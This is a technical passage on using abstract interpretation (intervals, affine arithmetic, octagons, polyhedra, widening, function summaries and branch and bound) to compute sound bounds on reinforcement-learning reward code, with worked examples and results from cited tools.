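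For other reward terms, the infinite bound is correct. If a reward subtracts 1/d for being near an obstacle, with the distance d in [0, 10], the penalty has no upper limit. Miné's division rule returns [−∞, ∞] for any denominator range that contains zero. A more precise rule can use d ≥ 0 to return [0.1, ∞] for 1/d. The reward term −1/d then has an upper bound of −0.1, and the tool can report that only its lower bound is missing.

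### Unit vectors

Reward code also compares directions through the dot product. For two vectors u and w in three dimensions, this is

u·w = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + u₃w₃.

If both vectors have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies in [−1, 1]. Each component also lies in [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds each of the three products by [−1, 1] and their sum by [−3, 3].

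No variable occurs twice here, so [−3, 3] is exact for the box of components. The box is too large because it includes vectors such as (1, 1, 1), whose length is about 1.73. The progress term had a similar problem, but an octagon could store its missing constraint. The missing constraint here, u₁² + u₂² + u₃² = 1, describes a sphere, which no polyhedron represents exactly.

If the analyzer knows that both vectors have length 1, it can use two equivalent formulas:

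u·w = 1 − ½·|u − w|² and u·w = ½·|u + w|² − 1.

Each component of u − w lies in [−2, 2], so its square lies in [0, 4] and |u − w|² lies in [0, 12]. The first formula gives [−5, 1]. The second gives [−1, 5] in the same way, and the intersection is [−1, 1].

If one vector is fixed along an axis, as in a reward for keeping the torso upright, the dot product is a single component of the other vector, and intervals already bound it exactly. For orientations stored as quaternions, which are four-component unit vectors, the interval bound on the dot product widens to [−4, 4].

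### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic tracks how intermediate results depend on the same inputs. It writes each input as a midpoint plus a multiple of a *noise symbol*, an unknown number in [−1, 1]. An input x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε. Everything computed from x uses the same ε, so linear dependencies cancel exactly. The set of states these forms describe is a *zonotope*, a polyhedron that is symmetric about its centre.

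A product creates terms such as ε², which the analysis replaces with a new noise symbol. Consider x − x² for x in [0, 1]. Squaring x gives 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25ε². Since ε² lies in [0, 1], the last term can be written as 0.125 + 0.125η, where η is a new symbol. Subtracting from x gives

x − x² = 0.125 − 0.125η,

so the range is [0, 0.25]. This is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The exactness is partly luck, because ε happens to cancel completely. On [0, 0.5], where the true range is also [0, 0.25], the same method gives [0, 0.3125].

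For the blended reward, affine arithmetic gives [−0.1, 0.25]. The upper bound is better than linearization's 0.3, but the lower bound is worse. Intersecting the two results gives [0, 0.25]. Affine arithmetic returns the same range whether the programmer writes the blend as XY + (1 − X)Z or Z + X(Y − Z). Interval arithmetic returns [0, 0.3] for the first form and [−0.2, 0.3] for the second.

For the direction term, the analysis must also approximate 1/√s by a line with a margin of error. With the best such line for s in [2, 8], affine arithmetic gives about [0.29, 1.16]. The upper bound is tighter than the one from interval arithmetic, but the lower bound is no tighter.

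According to Miné, linearization is easier to use with joins, loops and domains such as octagons than affine arithmetic is, because it relates the program's own variables instead of introducing artificial ones.

### Mean-value forms and derivatives

A *mean-value form* bounds a function through its derivative. Let m be the midpoint of an interval X, and let D be an interval that contains the derivative of f everywhere on X. Then

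f(x) ∈ f(m) + D·(X − m) for every x in X.

For x − x² on [0, 1], the derivative 1 − 2x lies in [−1, 1] and the value at the midpoint is 0.25, so the mean-value form gives 0.25 + [−1, 1]·[−0.5, 0.5] = [−0.25, 0.75]. This interval is half as wide as the plain interval bound. A *Taylor form* extends the mean-value form to higher derivatives.

On a wide box, the mean-value form can give looser bounds than plain intervals. For the direction term on [1, 2]², it gives about [−0.71, 2.12], because the bounds on both derivatives are loose.

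The signs of the derivatives are more useful here. On this box, the derivative with respect to x, y²/(x²+y²)^(3/2), is always positive, and the derivative with respect to y, −xy/(x²+y²)^(3/2), is always negative. The term is therefore smallest at x = 1, y = 2 and largest at x = 2, y = 1, and evaluating it at these two corners gives its exact range.

The dependency problem can also affect the derivatives. A tool that applies the quotient rule without simplifying gets 1/√(x²+y²) − x²/(x²+y²)^(3/2) for the first derivative. The interval bound on this expression is about [−1.06, 0.66], which doesn't show that the derivative is positive.

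### Splitting the input box

Splitting the input box made the bound on the height term exact in the section on branches. It can also tighten the bound on a nonlinear term, and it works with any of the methods above. For x − x² on [0, 1], it narrows the bound as follows:

| Method | Width with 1 piece | 2 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Linearization | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
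| Mean-value form | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| True range | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an even number n of equal pieces, the interval bound is too wide by 2/n and the mean-value bound by 1/n². Getting within 0.01 of the true width therefore takes 200 pieces with intervals and 10 with the mean-value form.

For the direction term, splitting both ranges in half creates four pieces and narrows the interval bound from [0.354, 1.414] to about [0.400, 1.109]. Splitting each range into four creates 16 pieces and gives about [0.424, 0.992].

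Splitting each of n variables into k parts creates kⁿ pieces, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. The running example has 24 inputs with known limits, so cutting each in half would create about 17 million pieces, and cutting each into four would create about 280 trillion. The analysis can avoid this by bounding each term separately and splitting only the inputs that need it for that term. In the example, only the direction term needs splitting, and it has two variables.

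Splitting can also use constraints that a box can't store. A dot product of two unit vectors in three dimensions has six inputs, so four parts per input give 4,096 pieces. In 960 of these, at least one vector has all its components between −0.5 and 0.5, so it is shorter than 1. The analysis can discard these pieces because they contain no allowed state. This doesn't yet improve the bound of [−3, 3], because the pieces next to (1, 1, 1) also contain vectors of length 1. With eight parts per input, the analysis can discard those pieces too, and the bound narrows to about [−1.81, 1.81], but there are 262,144 pieces to check.

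### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* saves computation by splitting only the pieces that could still contain the maximum or minimum. To find the maximum of x − x², the search first evaluates the function at some input, such as x = 0.5, and gets 0.25. With four pieces, the interval upper bounds are 0.25, 0.4375, 0.5 and 0.4375. The search can discard the first piece, because nothing in it exceeds the value already found. It then splits the piece with the highest bound and repeats until the highest remaining bound is close enough to the best value found.

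The true maximum always lies between these two numbers. The designer therefore learns how tight the bound is, which a sound bound alone doesn't show.

Recent solvers combine this search with linear relaxation, which bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions. For √s with s in [2, 8], the lower line connects the endpoints of the curve. The upper line is parallel to it and touches the curve at s = 4.5, about 0.118 above the lower line. Starting from the output, the solver replaces each operation by one of its lines until only the inputs remain. A linear function is easy to minimize over a box, so the solver gets a bound without solving a linear program.

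GEAR works this way and has rules for products, ratios, roots and exponentials. Zhou and colleagues also bound x/y directly instead of multiplying x by a bound on 1/y. For x in [1, 3] and y in [0.5, 2], this raises the lower bound on x/y from 0.32 to the exact value, 0.5.

GEAR was tested for up to 180 seconds on each of 505 optimization problems with continuous variables and finite limits. A problem counted as solved if the gap between the guaranteed bound and the best value found was at most 0.01% of the larger of the two (or of 1, for small values).

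| Solver | Problems solved out of 505 |
|---|---|
| GEAR | 421 |
| Gurobi | 401 |
| SCIP | 364 |
| BARON | 297 |

GEAR solved 16 problems that none of the six competing global solvers could, and all 16 had exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. It solved 293 of its 421 problems without splitting on the graphics processor, and the rest took a median of 318 boxes. It solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables, and on easy problems it was much slower than the best competitor because it needs a few seconds to start.

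When GEAR computes bounds, it adds a multiple of each constraint to the objective, much as Gomber and colleagues do for octagons. If a solver minimizes x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 0.5 but ignores the constraint when computing bounds, the piece that contains 0 keeps a lower bound of 0 however often the solver splits. Adding GEAR's bounds, together with a step that uses the constraints to shrink boxes, raised the number of solved problems from 269 to 366. For reward code, the same technique could use the 0.05 limit in the progress term.

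The benchmark contained no reward functions, but GEAR did best on problems that have nested nonlinear functions and few constraints, as many reward terms do. A reward analyzer would still have to handle branches and unbounded inputs separately. It would also need a safety margin for rounding, because the paper's soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic.

Where the search splits affects how many cases a verifier can prove. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) splits the ranges of intermediate results, because a neural network for images has thousands of inputs and splitting those is impractical. On a network built from sine functions, this method raised the number of verified cases from 4 to 60 out of 100. A simpler rule for choosing what to split, combined with always splitting in the middle, verified only 9. On a benchmark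 that checks plans for power plants against nonlinear physical constraints, the method verified 22 of 23 cases, up from 16 without splitting. The remaining case had a counterexample.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to neural networks that control a simulated vehicle or aircraft over many time steps. Splitting intermediate states as well as the initial state made the final bounds 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter by volume for the same number of pieces. The paper also compares two ways of relaxing products such as speed times the cosine of the heading. Relaxing the speed, the cosine and their product separately gave a volume 3.3 times smaller than relaxing the whole expression at once, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. A reward function usually covers a single time step and has only a few such products, so an analyzer could probably use the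 slower method.

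## Loops and widening

The bound on the effort term has so far assumed that the code writes out all seventeen squares. Reward code is more likely to add them in a loop:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < 17:
    s = s + a[i]**2
    i = i + 1
r_effort = -0.1 * s
```

Each square lies in [0, 0.16], so s ends up in [0, 2.72] and the effort term in [−0.272, 0]. To find these ranges, the analysis has to handle loops, where statements run repeatedly on their own results.

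### Loop invariants

The analysis looks for a set of states that covers every visit to the loop head, the point just before the test. Let S₀ be the set of states in which the program first arrives there. For any set X, let body(X) be the states that come out of the loop body after one round, starting from the states in X that pass the test. Define

F(X) = S₀ ∪ body(X).

If F(X) ⊆ X, then X contains S₀, and therefore every state after one round, two rounds, and so on. Such a set is an *inductive invariant*. The smallest one is a *fixed point* of F, meaning that F(X) = X, and it consists of exactly the states that occur at the loop head. Any larger inductive invariant still gives a sound bound.

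A condition can hold at every visit to the loop head without being inductive. For example, s ≤ 2.72 always holds there, but it also allows the state i = 0, s = 2.72. The code never reaches that state, but one more round from it can produce s = 2.88. The condition s ≤ 0.16·i excludes that state and is inductive, because each round adds at most 0.16 to s and exactly 0.16 to 0.16·i.

Intervals can't express a condition that links s to i. If the analysis simply applies F again and again, it gets these intervals at the loop head:

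| Round | i | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.16] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 0.32] |
| 17 | [0, 17] | [0, 2.72] |
| 18 | [0, 17] | [0, 2.88] |
| 19 | [0, 17] | [0, 3.04] |

The test stops i at 17, but nothing stops s. The real loop ends after 17 rounds, while the analysis of it never ends.

### Widening and narrowing

*Widening* forces the analysis to stop. The standard rule for intervals compares the old interval with the new one, keeps each limit that hasn't moved outward, and replaces the others with ∞ or −∞. Each limit can be replaced only once, so there are at most two replacements per variable.

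*Narrowing* can then recover some precision by applying F again and replacing infinite limits with finite ones where F provides them. This is sound because F(X) contains every reachable state whenever X does. The analysis has to continue widening until nothing changes, since the sets before that point may miss some reachable states, but it can stop narrowing at any time.

| Step | i | s |
|---|---|---|
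| Start | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Apply F | [0, 1] | [0, 0.16] |
| Widen | [0, ∞] | [0, ∞] |
| Apply F (nothing new, so stable) | [0, 17] | [0, ∞] |
| Narrow | [0, 17] | [0, ∞] |

Narrowing recovers the limit on i because the loop tests i. No test limits s, so F maps [0, ∞] to itself. The computed range of the effort term is then [−∞, 0], so the analysis finds no lower bound for the whole reward. A better widening rule wouldn't help, because no finite interval for s is inductive. Another round raises any upper limit c to c + 0.16.

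Where the analysis widens also affects the bounds it finds. Miné recommends widening at the loop head, because the test comes right after it and can tighten the widened bounds. In his example, a loop counts from 0 to 40. Before any narrowing, widening at the head puts the counter in [1, 40] after each increment, while widening just after the test gives [1, ∞].

A larger input box can give a tighter bound. In another of Miné's examples, a loop adds 2 to V while V ≤ 50. If V starts at 1, widening gives [51, ∞] after the loop. If V can start anywhere in [1, 52], the first round adds no new values, so the analysis never widens and returns [51, 52]. Narrowing fixes the loose bound for this loop. A designer who shrinks the input box and gets a looser bound can keep the old bound, which is still sound.

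### Relating the sum to the counter

Octagons can store s − i ≤ 0, which holds at the start, when both variables are 0. After one round, i is 1 and s can be as large as 0.16, so widening deletes the starting limits i ≤ 0 and s ≤ 0. It keeps s − i ≤ 0, because s − i is now at most −0.84, and this constraint also holds after every later round. Narrowing then restores i ≤ 17. After the loop, i equals 17, so s is at most 17 and the effort term is at least −1.7. Narrowing can lower the bound on s slightly, to 16.16, because the last addition starts with i ≤ 16 and therefore s ≤ 16.

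This works only because the squares are smaller than the counter's step of 1. If a motor's action could reach 2, its square could be 4, so widening would also delete s − i ≤ 0 and s would have no upper bound. The bound also depends on where the code applies the weight. If the loop subtracted 0.1·a[i]² from the reward directly, the octagon would keep only r_effort ≥ −i, and the bound from this constraint would be −17 instead of −1.7.

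Polyhedra can store the exact slope. If the analysis runs one round before it starts to widen, the possible states (i, s) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.16). The inequalities s ≥ 0, s ≤ 0.16·i and i ≤ 1 describe this triangle. The next round extends it to i = 2. Widening deletes i ≤ 1, the only inequality that the new states violate. The remaining two are stable, and narrowing adds i ≤ 17. After the loop, s is at most 0.16·17 = 2.72, which is exact.

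| Method | Upper bound on s | Lower bound on the effort term | Lower bound on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Octagons, from s ≤ i | 17 | −1.7 | −3.003 |
| Polyhedra | 2.72 | −0.272 | −1.575 |
| Intervals with full unrolling | 2.72 | −0.272 | −1.575 |

The last column uses the exact ranges of the other terms.

The polyhedral bound is exact only because all seventeen motors have the same limits. If one action could reach 1 while the others stayed within 0.4, the analysis would have to allow a square of 1 in every round, because the statement in the loop reads a[i] for any i from 0 to 16. It would return 17, although the true maximum is 16·0.16 + 1 = 3.56. Unrolling the loop gives 3.56 if the analyzer stores a separate interval for each array element. Blanchet and colleagues support this in Astrée, along with an option that stores one interval for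 a whole array, which takes less memory and computation.

### Delayed widening and unrolling

The polyhedral analysis waited one round before widening. This *delayed widening* helps whenever the first rounds of a loop differ from the later ones. For example, a flag V might start at 0, change to 1 in the first round and then stay there. Immediate widening replaces the rising upper limit with ∞ and returns [0, ∞]. With a delay of one round, the interval settles at [0, 1] before widening begins.

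*Unrolling* goes further and keeps a separate description for each round. The value of i is exactly 0 in the first copy of the loop body, exactly 1 in the second, and so on. The upper limit on s rises from 0.16 to 0.32 and finally to 2.72. After the seventeenth copy, i = 17 fails the test, so no state enters another round and the analysis never has to widen. For the effort term, this takes only a few dozen interval operations.

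The analysis can fully unroll a loop if the number of iterations is constant, such as the number of joints. If the number is an input, such as the number of contacts, the input box only needs to give an upper limit for it. The analysis can then unroll the loop up to that limit and join the states that exit earlier.

A loop that runs until a result converges has no such limit. Suppose the code computes the length in the direction term itself, with q = x² + y² in [2, 8]:

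```
g = 3
while abs(g*g - q) > 1e-6:
    g = (g + q/g) / 2
```

The real loop finishes within four rounds. But g occurs twice in the update, so the dependency problem makes the interval computed for g grow. The first three rounds give about [1.83, 2.83], [1.27, 3.60] and [0.91, 4.95]. The analysis can never rule out another round, so unrolling doesn't end.

Here the loop's test bounds g, even if widening has removed every limit on it. When the loop ends, g² and q differ by at most 10⁻⁶, so g² is at most 8.000001 and g lies within ±2.829. To use such a test, the analyzer has to work backwards from the expression to the variable. Miné describes a procedure that computes an interval for each part of the expression, intersects the final interval with the values the test allows, and passes the tighter limits back to the variables. The resulting bound covers every value the loop can return, but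 it doesn't prove that the loop ends.

### Averages that persist between steps

Some variables keep their values from one time step to the next. For example, reward code may smooth an error e in [0, 1] with a running average:

```
y = 0.9*y + 0.1*e
```

In a single call, y is another input, with no limits unless the programmer supplies them. The analysis can derive limits by treating the whole episode as a loop that reads a new state, updates y and computes the reward. The flight-control programs that Blanchet and colleagues analyzed have the same structure, a loop that reads sensors, updates stored variables, writes outputs and waits for the next clock tick.

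If y starts at 0, its upper bound after successive steps is 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on. After k steps it is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so plain iteration never ends in exact arithmetic. Ordinary widening returns [0, ∞], and narrowing can't improve this, because 0.9·∞ + 0.1 is still ∞.

Unlike the sum in the effort loop, y has finite inductive intervals. The interval [0, c] is inductive if 0.9c + 0.1 ≤ c, which holds for every c ≥ 1. *Widening with thresholds* can find one, because it moves a growing limit to the next number on a list instead of to infinity. If the list contains 1, the first widening gives [0, 1]. Since 0.9·1 + 0.1·1 = 1, this interval is stable and therefore exact.

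If the list contains 2 but not 1, the result is [0, 2]. The standard narrowing rule does not change finite limits, but the analysis can apply F a fixed number of times and intersect the results. The upper limit then falls to 1.9, then 1.81, and is below 1.01 after 44 applications. Starting from [0, ∞] would give no improvement, because [0, ∞] is a fixed point of F.

Blanchet and colleagues give a general bound: if a variable starts at x₀ and the loop computes x = αx + β, with 0 ≤ α < 1, then x stays within ±M for any M that is at least |x₀| and at least |β|/(1−α). A threshold list only has to contain one such M. Astrée uses a list that grows by a constant factor. Miné suggests powers of 2, which keep such a bound within about twice its smallest possible value.

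Rounding can make the stability check fail at the exact limit. The 64-bit numbers nearest to 0.9 and 0.1 add up to slightly more than 1. With outward rounding, the new limit is about 1.0000000000000002, so the analysis rejects 1 and moves to the next threshold. Astrée avoids this by enlarging each computed interval by a small margin during the iteration and leaving out the margin when it checks for stability. A designer can also add 1.001 to the list of thresholds, since 0.9·1.001 + 0.1 is 1.0009, which is below 1.001.

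Some filters need a different domain. A second-order filter computes its new value from the last two, for example as

x_new = 1.5·x − 0.7·x_old + t,

with t in [−1, 1]. If both earlier values can be as large as M, interval arithmetic allows 2.2M + 1, so no finite box is inductive. Starting from 0, the filter actually stays within about ±9.3. Blanchet and colleagues added a domain of ellipses for such code. For these numbers, their formula keeps x² − 1.5·x·x_old + 0.7·x_old² below about 37.5, which limits x to about ±13.8.

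### Counters that persist between steps

A running average forgets old values, but a counter doesn't. Suppose the code counts the steps since a foot last touched the ground and subtracts a penalty in proportion:

```
if contact:
    n = 0
else:
    n = n + 1
```

The reset doesn't limit n, because the foot may never touch the ground. If episodes can be arbitrarily long, the true range of n is [0, ∞], so no threshold list can give a tighter bound.

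The programmer can add a limit by writing `n = min(n + 1, 40)`. Widening still jumps to ∞, but applying F again brings the upper limit back to 40. A reset at a fixed count is harder to analyze. In one of Miné's examples, each round either leaves a counter unchanged or adds 1 and then resets it to 0 if it exceeds 40. Narrowing fails because a round that changes nothing maps [0, ∞] to itself. Widening with a threshold list that contains 40 gives the exact range, [0, 40].

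If the code has no limit of its own, the analysis can use the maximum length of an episode. Blanchet and colleagues had the same problem with counters of external events, which caused many false alarms about overflow. These counters rise at most once per clock tick, and the system can run only for a limited time. Their analyzer, Astrée, therefore adds a hidden clock variable and bounds both the difference and the sum of each variable and the clock. In the main program they analyzed, the final loop invariant contained 25,400 such constraints.

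For an episode of at most 1,000 steps, n ≤ clock gives n ≤ 1,000. As in the effort loop, the unit affects how tight the bound is. If the code adds 0.02 seconds per step instead of 1, the constraint still gives a bound of 1,000, although the true limit is 20 seconds. If the code counts whole steps and multiplies by 0.02 afterwards, the bound is exactly 20.

### The episode as a loop

The total reward is another sum in the outer loop. Over 1,000 steps without discounting, the running example's total lies between about −1,575 and 2,144. The earlier limit on the discounted return, r_max/(1−γ), follows from the formula for averages, because the return at each step is r plus γ times the return from the next step on.

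Bounds like these assume that every step can be the best possible one, which may be impossible. For example, the progress term contributes at most 0.25 per step, which gives a bound of 250 over 1,000 steps. But if each d_prev is the previous step's d, the intermediate distances cancel, and the total is 5 × (starting distance − final distance). The starting distance is at most 10, so the total is at most 50. The analysis can find this bound only if it includes the code that copies d into d_prev. An octagon can then store p + d ≤ 10, where p is the sum of d_prev − d so far, and this constraint holds at every step.

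Unrolling the first step of the episode also tightens the bound on the discounted return. If d_prev is left over from the previous episode, the reward at that step can reach about 51.9. Applying that bound to every step gives an upper bound of about 5,189 on the return. If the analysis treats the first step separately and the later rewards stay below 2.144, the upper bound falls to about 264.

To determine which rewards can follow one another, the analysis also has to track the policy and the simulator. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, do this with a system called Carol. It trains a policy together with a neural network that predicts the next state and the reward. It then computes a lower bound on the accumulated reward when an adversary may slightly alter every observation the policy receives.

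Their two-step example starts at s = 1. The reward and the next state are both s + a, except that the next state also includes random noise that averages to zero. The policy sets a equal to the observed state, which may be off by up to 0.5. The first action then lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second action lies in [1, 3] and the second reward in [2.5, 5.5]. The total reward lies in [4, 8]. This interval is exact because increasing either observation error never lowers a reward.

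A policy that corrects errors is much harder to bound with intervals. Suppose the policy sets a to minus the observed state and there is no noise. The real state then stays within ±0.5 after the first step, because each action cancels the previous state except for the observation error. Because of the dependency problem, the errors add up in interval arithmetic instead of cancelling, so the computed limits are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.5 after the first three steps, and ±511.5 after ten.

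Carol uses intervals during training and a slower, more precise method for the final certificates. The experiments cover four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Certification allowed errors of only 1/255 in each observed value, compared with 0.05 or 0.075 in training. Even with these smaller errors, Carol gave no good certificate for Ant over 10 steps or for HalfCheetah over 20, whereas a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. Its certified bounds were still better than those of the other training methods tested.

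The learned model adds another source of error. Yang and colleagues measure its prediction errors and widen each predicted state and reward by a margin that covers 90% of them. If the margin holds with probability 0.9 at each step, the guaranteed probability that it holds at every step is only 35% over ten steps and 12% over twenty. Their theorem accounts for this with a correction that grows with the number of steps.

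Carol's bound holds with a stated probability and uses rewards from the learned model. An analyzer for reward code could instead bound the actual reward function on the box of states at each step. Only the predicted states would then need a margin for model error, though the state boxes could still grow.

Certifying one decision at a time avoids this growth. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), called Canopy in a later version of the paper, applies the box domain to a neural network that controls internet traffic by adjusting how much data a sender may have in transit. The requirements include not raising this amount while recent delays are long and not lowering it while they are short.

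The abstract interpreter computes one term of the training reward, the fraction of the output interval that meets the requirement. This term lies in [0, 1], but a loose interval can lower it even if the network's real outputs are all acceptable. To reduce this effect, C3 splits the range of delays into 5 pieces during training. The evaluation uses 50 pieces at each time step.

For long delays, C3 proved the requirement on average for 54% to 69% of the pieces, depending on network type and buffer size. Orca, the controller it builds on, reached 24% to 44%. For short delays, the figures were 67% to 75% for C3 and 14% to 43% for Orca. All 50 pieces passed at 50% to 66% of time steps for long delays and at 62% to 71% for short ones. These certificates cover single decisions, so they do not bound the controller's accumulated reward.

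## Calls into library and simulator code

The contact term uses a force F that the reward code gets from the simulator:

```
F = sim.contact_force()
r_contact = -np.clip(F, 0, 0.5)
```

An analyzer of Python source applies a rule to each instruction in a program's text. It can't do this for either of these calls, because a physics engine is usually a compiled library with no Python source, and NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, does most of its arithmetic in compiled C. Such calls are common. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2021), in *A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions*, report that one in five of the 200 most downloaded Python libraries on GitHub contains C code.

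### Unknown calls

If the analysis has no information about a function, it must assign top to the result, because any narrower range could exclude a value that the function returns. The call may also change existing data, so the analysis must set everything the call could change to top as well. For example, `sim.step()` may overwrite the arrays that hold the robot's position and speed. A number in a local variable keeps its range, since the called function can't overwrite it.

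Top is good enough for the contact term because the clip keeps the term in [−0.5, 0] and the whole reward in [−1.575, 2.144]. Without the clip, the term is −F, which could be any number, so the reward has no bound on either side. Adding the constraint F ≥ 0, which holds because F is the magnitude of a force, restores the upper bound of 2.144. The lower bound stays at −∞ unless F also has an upper bound.

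Top also includes results that aren't ordinary numbers. Clipping doesn't remove "not a number", so a tool should keep a separate flag for it next to each interval. The call might also return an array with one force per foot, in which case the term is an array too. A Python analyzer therefore has to know a value's type before it can apply an interval rule. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) explains that the analyzer Mopsa treats a Python `+` as mathematical addition only if both operands are integers and don't define their own addition.

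### Function summaries

A *function summary*, also called a stub, is a rule that computes a function's output range from its input ranges. With a summary, the analysis doesn't need the function's source. The following rules are for x in [a, b], or for xᵢ in [aᵢ, bᵢ] if the function takes n numbers:

| Function | Output range |
|---|---|
| exp(x) | [exp(a), exp(b)] |
| tanh(x) | [tanh(a), tanh(b)] |
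| √x, if a ≥ 0 | [√a, √b] |
| arccos(x), if −1 ≤ a and b ≤ 1 | [arccos(b), arccos(a)] |
| sum | [a₁ + … + aₙ, b₁ + … + bₙ] |
| mean | the range of the sum, divided by n |
| max | [max(a₁, …, aₙ), max(b₁, …, bₙ)] |
| vector norm, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²) | [√(l₁ + … + lₙ), √(h₁ + … + hₙ)], where [lᵢ, hᵢ] is the range of xᵢ² from the squaring rule |

All of these are exact, apart from rounding, if the inputs vary independently. A library's exp can be off in the last digits, so its summary needs a somewhat larger margin than basic arithmetic does.

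The endpoints of an interval aren't enough to bound a function that both rises and falls within it. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) also evaluates such a function at every critical point inside the interval. For the sine on [0, 3], the endpoints give 0 and about 0.14, and the critical point π/2 gives the true maximum, 1.

If an input range extends beyond the values a function accepts, the analysis can cut the range down to the accepted part and set a "not a number" flag. For example, reward code might compute the angle between two 3D unit vectors as the arccos of their dot product. Intervals bound the dot product by [−3, 3], so the summary for arccos returns [0, π] and sets the flag. The flag is useful because rounding can push the dot product of two equal unit vectors slightly above 1. Clipping the dot product to [−1, 1] before taking the arccos prevents the invalid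 input.

A summary that returns a plain range loses the relation between output and inputs. Suppose the direction term calls a library for the length:

```
n = np.linalg.norm([x, y])
r_direction = x / n
```

For x and y in [1, 2], the summary bounds n to [1.414, 2.828], and the division gives the same loose range as before, [0.354, 1.414]. The call also hides the formula x² + y², so an analyzer cannot rewrite it to repeat fewer variables.

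A better summary would return constraints as well as ranges. The length of a vector is never less than any of its components, so n ≥ x and n ≥ y. An octagon can store both constraints. For the difference x − n, the ranges alone give an upper bound of 0.586, and adding n ≥ x lowers it to 0. The true maximum is about −0.236. For the ratio, n ≥ x implies x/n ≤ 1, but the analyzer can derive this bound only if its division rule looks up the constraint.

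If the source of a function is available, the tool can derive a summary by analysing the body. One summary for all calls is often too loose, though. Consider a small helper that many reward terms could share:

```
def closeness(e, s):
    return np.exp(-e**2 / s)
```

If s can be any number, including a negative one, the result has no upper limit. In a call with s = 0.25, the result lies in [0, 1]. Monat and colleagues argue that Python can't be analyzed precisely without knowing the values at each call, so Mopsa reanalyzes the function body with those values.

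### Arrays

Reward code often keeps many numbers in one array. As in the effort loop, an analysis can store one range per element or a single range for the whole array. Suppose the simulator passes the 24 bounded inputs of the running example in an array called `obs`. The smallest interval that covers them all is [−5, 10], because the speed can be −5 and the distances can be 10. If the analysis uses this range for every element, each aᵢ² can be as large as 100, so the effort term's range grows from [−0.272, 0] to [−170, 0]. The direction term loses its bounds, because the analysis can no longer rule out x² + y² = 0.

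A compromise between the two is to divide an array into blocks and store one range per block. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) presents RANUM, a tool that uses this design, which it takes from an earlier tool called DEBAR. For `obs`, eight ranges, one for the seventeen actions and one for each of the seven other inputs, would give the same bounds as 24 separate ones.

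Parallel simulation makes the arrays much larger. With 4,096 robots and seventeen motors each, the array of actions has 69,632 elements. All robots run the same code on the same input box, so one range per motor is enough as long as the code doesn't mix values from different robots. If the code subtracts the average reward of all robots from each reward, for example, the analysis treats the average as independent of the reward and returns too wide a range.

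A single range for an array also makes it hard to use assignments to single elements. Suppose F is an array of contact forces and the code limits them one by one:

```
for i in range(len(F)):
    F[i] = min(F[i], 0.5)
```

After an assignment to one element, the others may still be large, so the analysis has to join the new value with the old range. The upper limit therefore stays at ∞, even after the loop. Calling `np.clip` on the whole array avoids this because it changes every element at once.

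If all elements of an array lie in [0, 0.16] but its length is unknown, their sum has no upper bound, though their mean still lies in [0, 0.16].

### Wrong summaries

A single unsound summary can make the final bound wrong. For example, a summary for `np.square` that only squares both endpoints returns [36, 36] for an error in [−6, 6]. The analysis then treats the speed term as always about 0 and computes an upper bound of 1.144 on the reward, although the reward can reach 2.144. The user has no reason to be suspicious, because the wrong range looks like an unusually tight one.

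According to *Nice to Meet You* (2025), unsound rules have caused LLVM and GCC, two widely used compiler systems, to produce incorrect machine code.

A tester can easily check a summary by picking an interval and a number inside it, running the real function on that number, and confirming that the result lies in the computed range. One failure proves the summary wrong, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove it right. The wrong rule for squares passes every test on [2, 6] but fails almost every test on [−6, 6], so tests should include intervals around zero, around each critical point and at the edges of the function's domain.

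To prove a summary sound, one can use an SMT solver to search for an interval and a number inside it for which the function's result lies outside the computed range. If the solver shows that there is none, the summary is sound for all inputs. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates such proofs for the rules that neural network verifiers use. Its tool, ProveSound, requires the rules to be written in ConstraintFlow, a small special-purpose language. Libraries such as ELINA and auto_LiRPA are too large and complicated to check directly, because their mathematics is mixed with low-level programming. A proof about a ConstraintFlow rule therefore doesn't cover a library's separate implementation of the same rule.

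### Generating summaries automatically

NumPy has hundreds of functions, so writing and proving all the summaries by hand would take a long time. Recent work generates rules and checks them automatically, mostly for compilers and neural networks. *Nice to Meet You* generates rules for integer operations in compilers. It builds each rule by intersecting several simpler ones. Each simpler rule is sound and tightens the result where the others are loose. All the rules come with proofs, and 17% are more precise than LLVM's.

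*Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization* (2026) also deals with machine integers. Its method can generate one rule for a whole sequence of operations, which has the same benefit as merging assignments before an octagon analysis. An analysis of reward code could use such a rule where the code divides a vector component by the norm.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write the rules. One model proposes several rules in ConstraintFlow, and a second repairs those with syntax errors. ProveSound then checks each rule. If all are unsound, the system uses sampled inputs to estimate how far each rule's bounds are violated, keeps the best rule, and gives it back to the first model with a counterexample.

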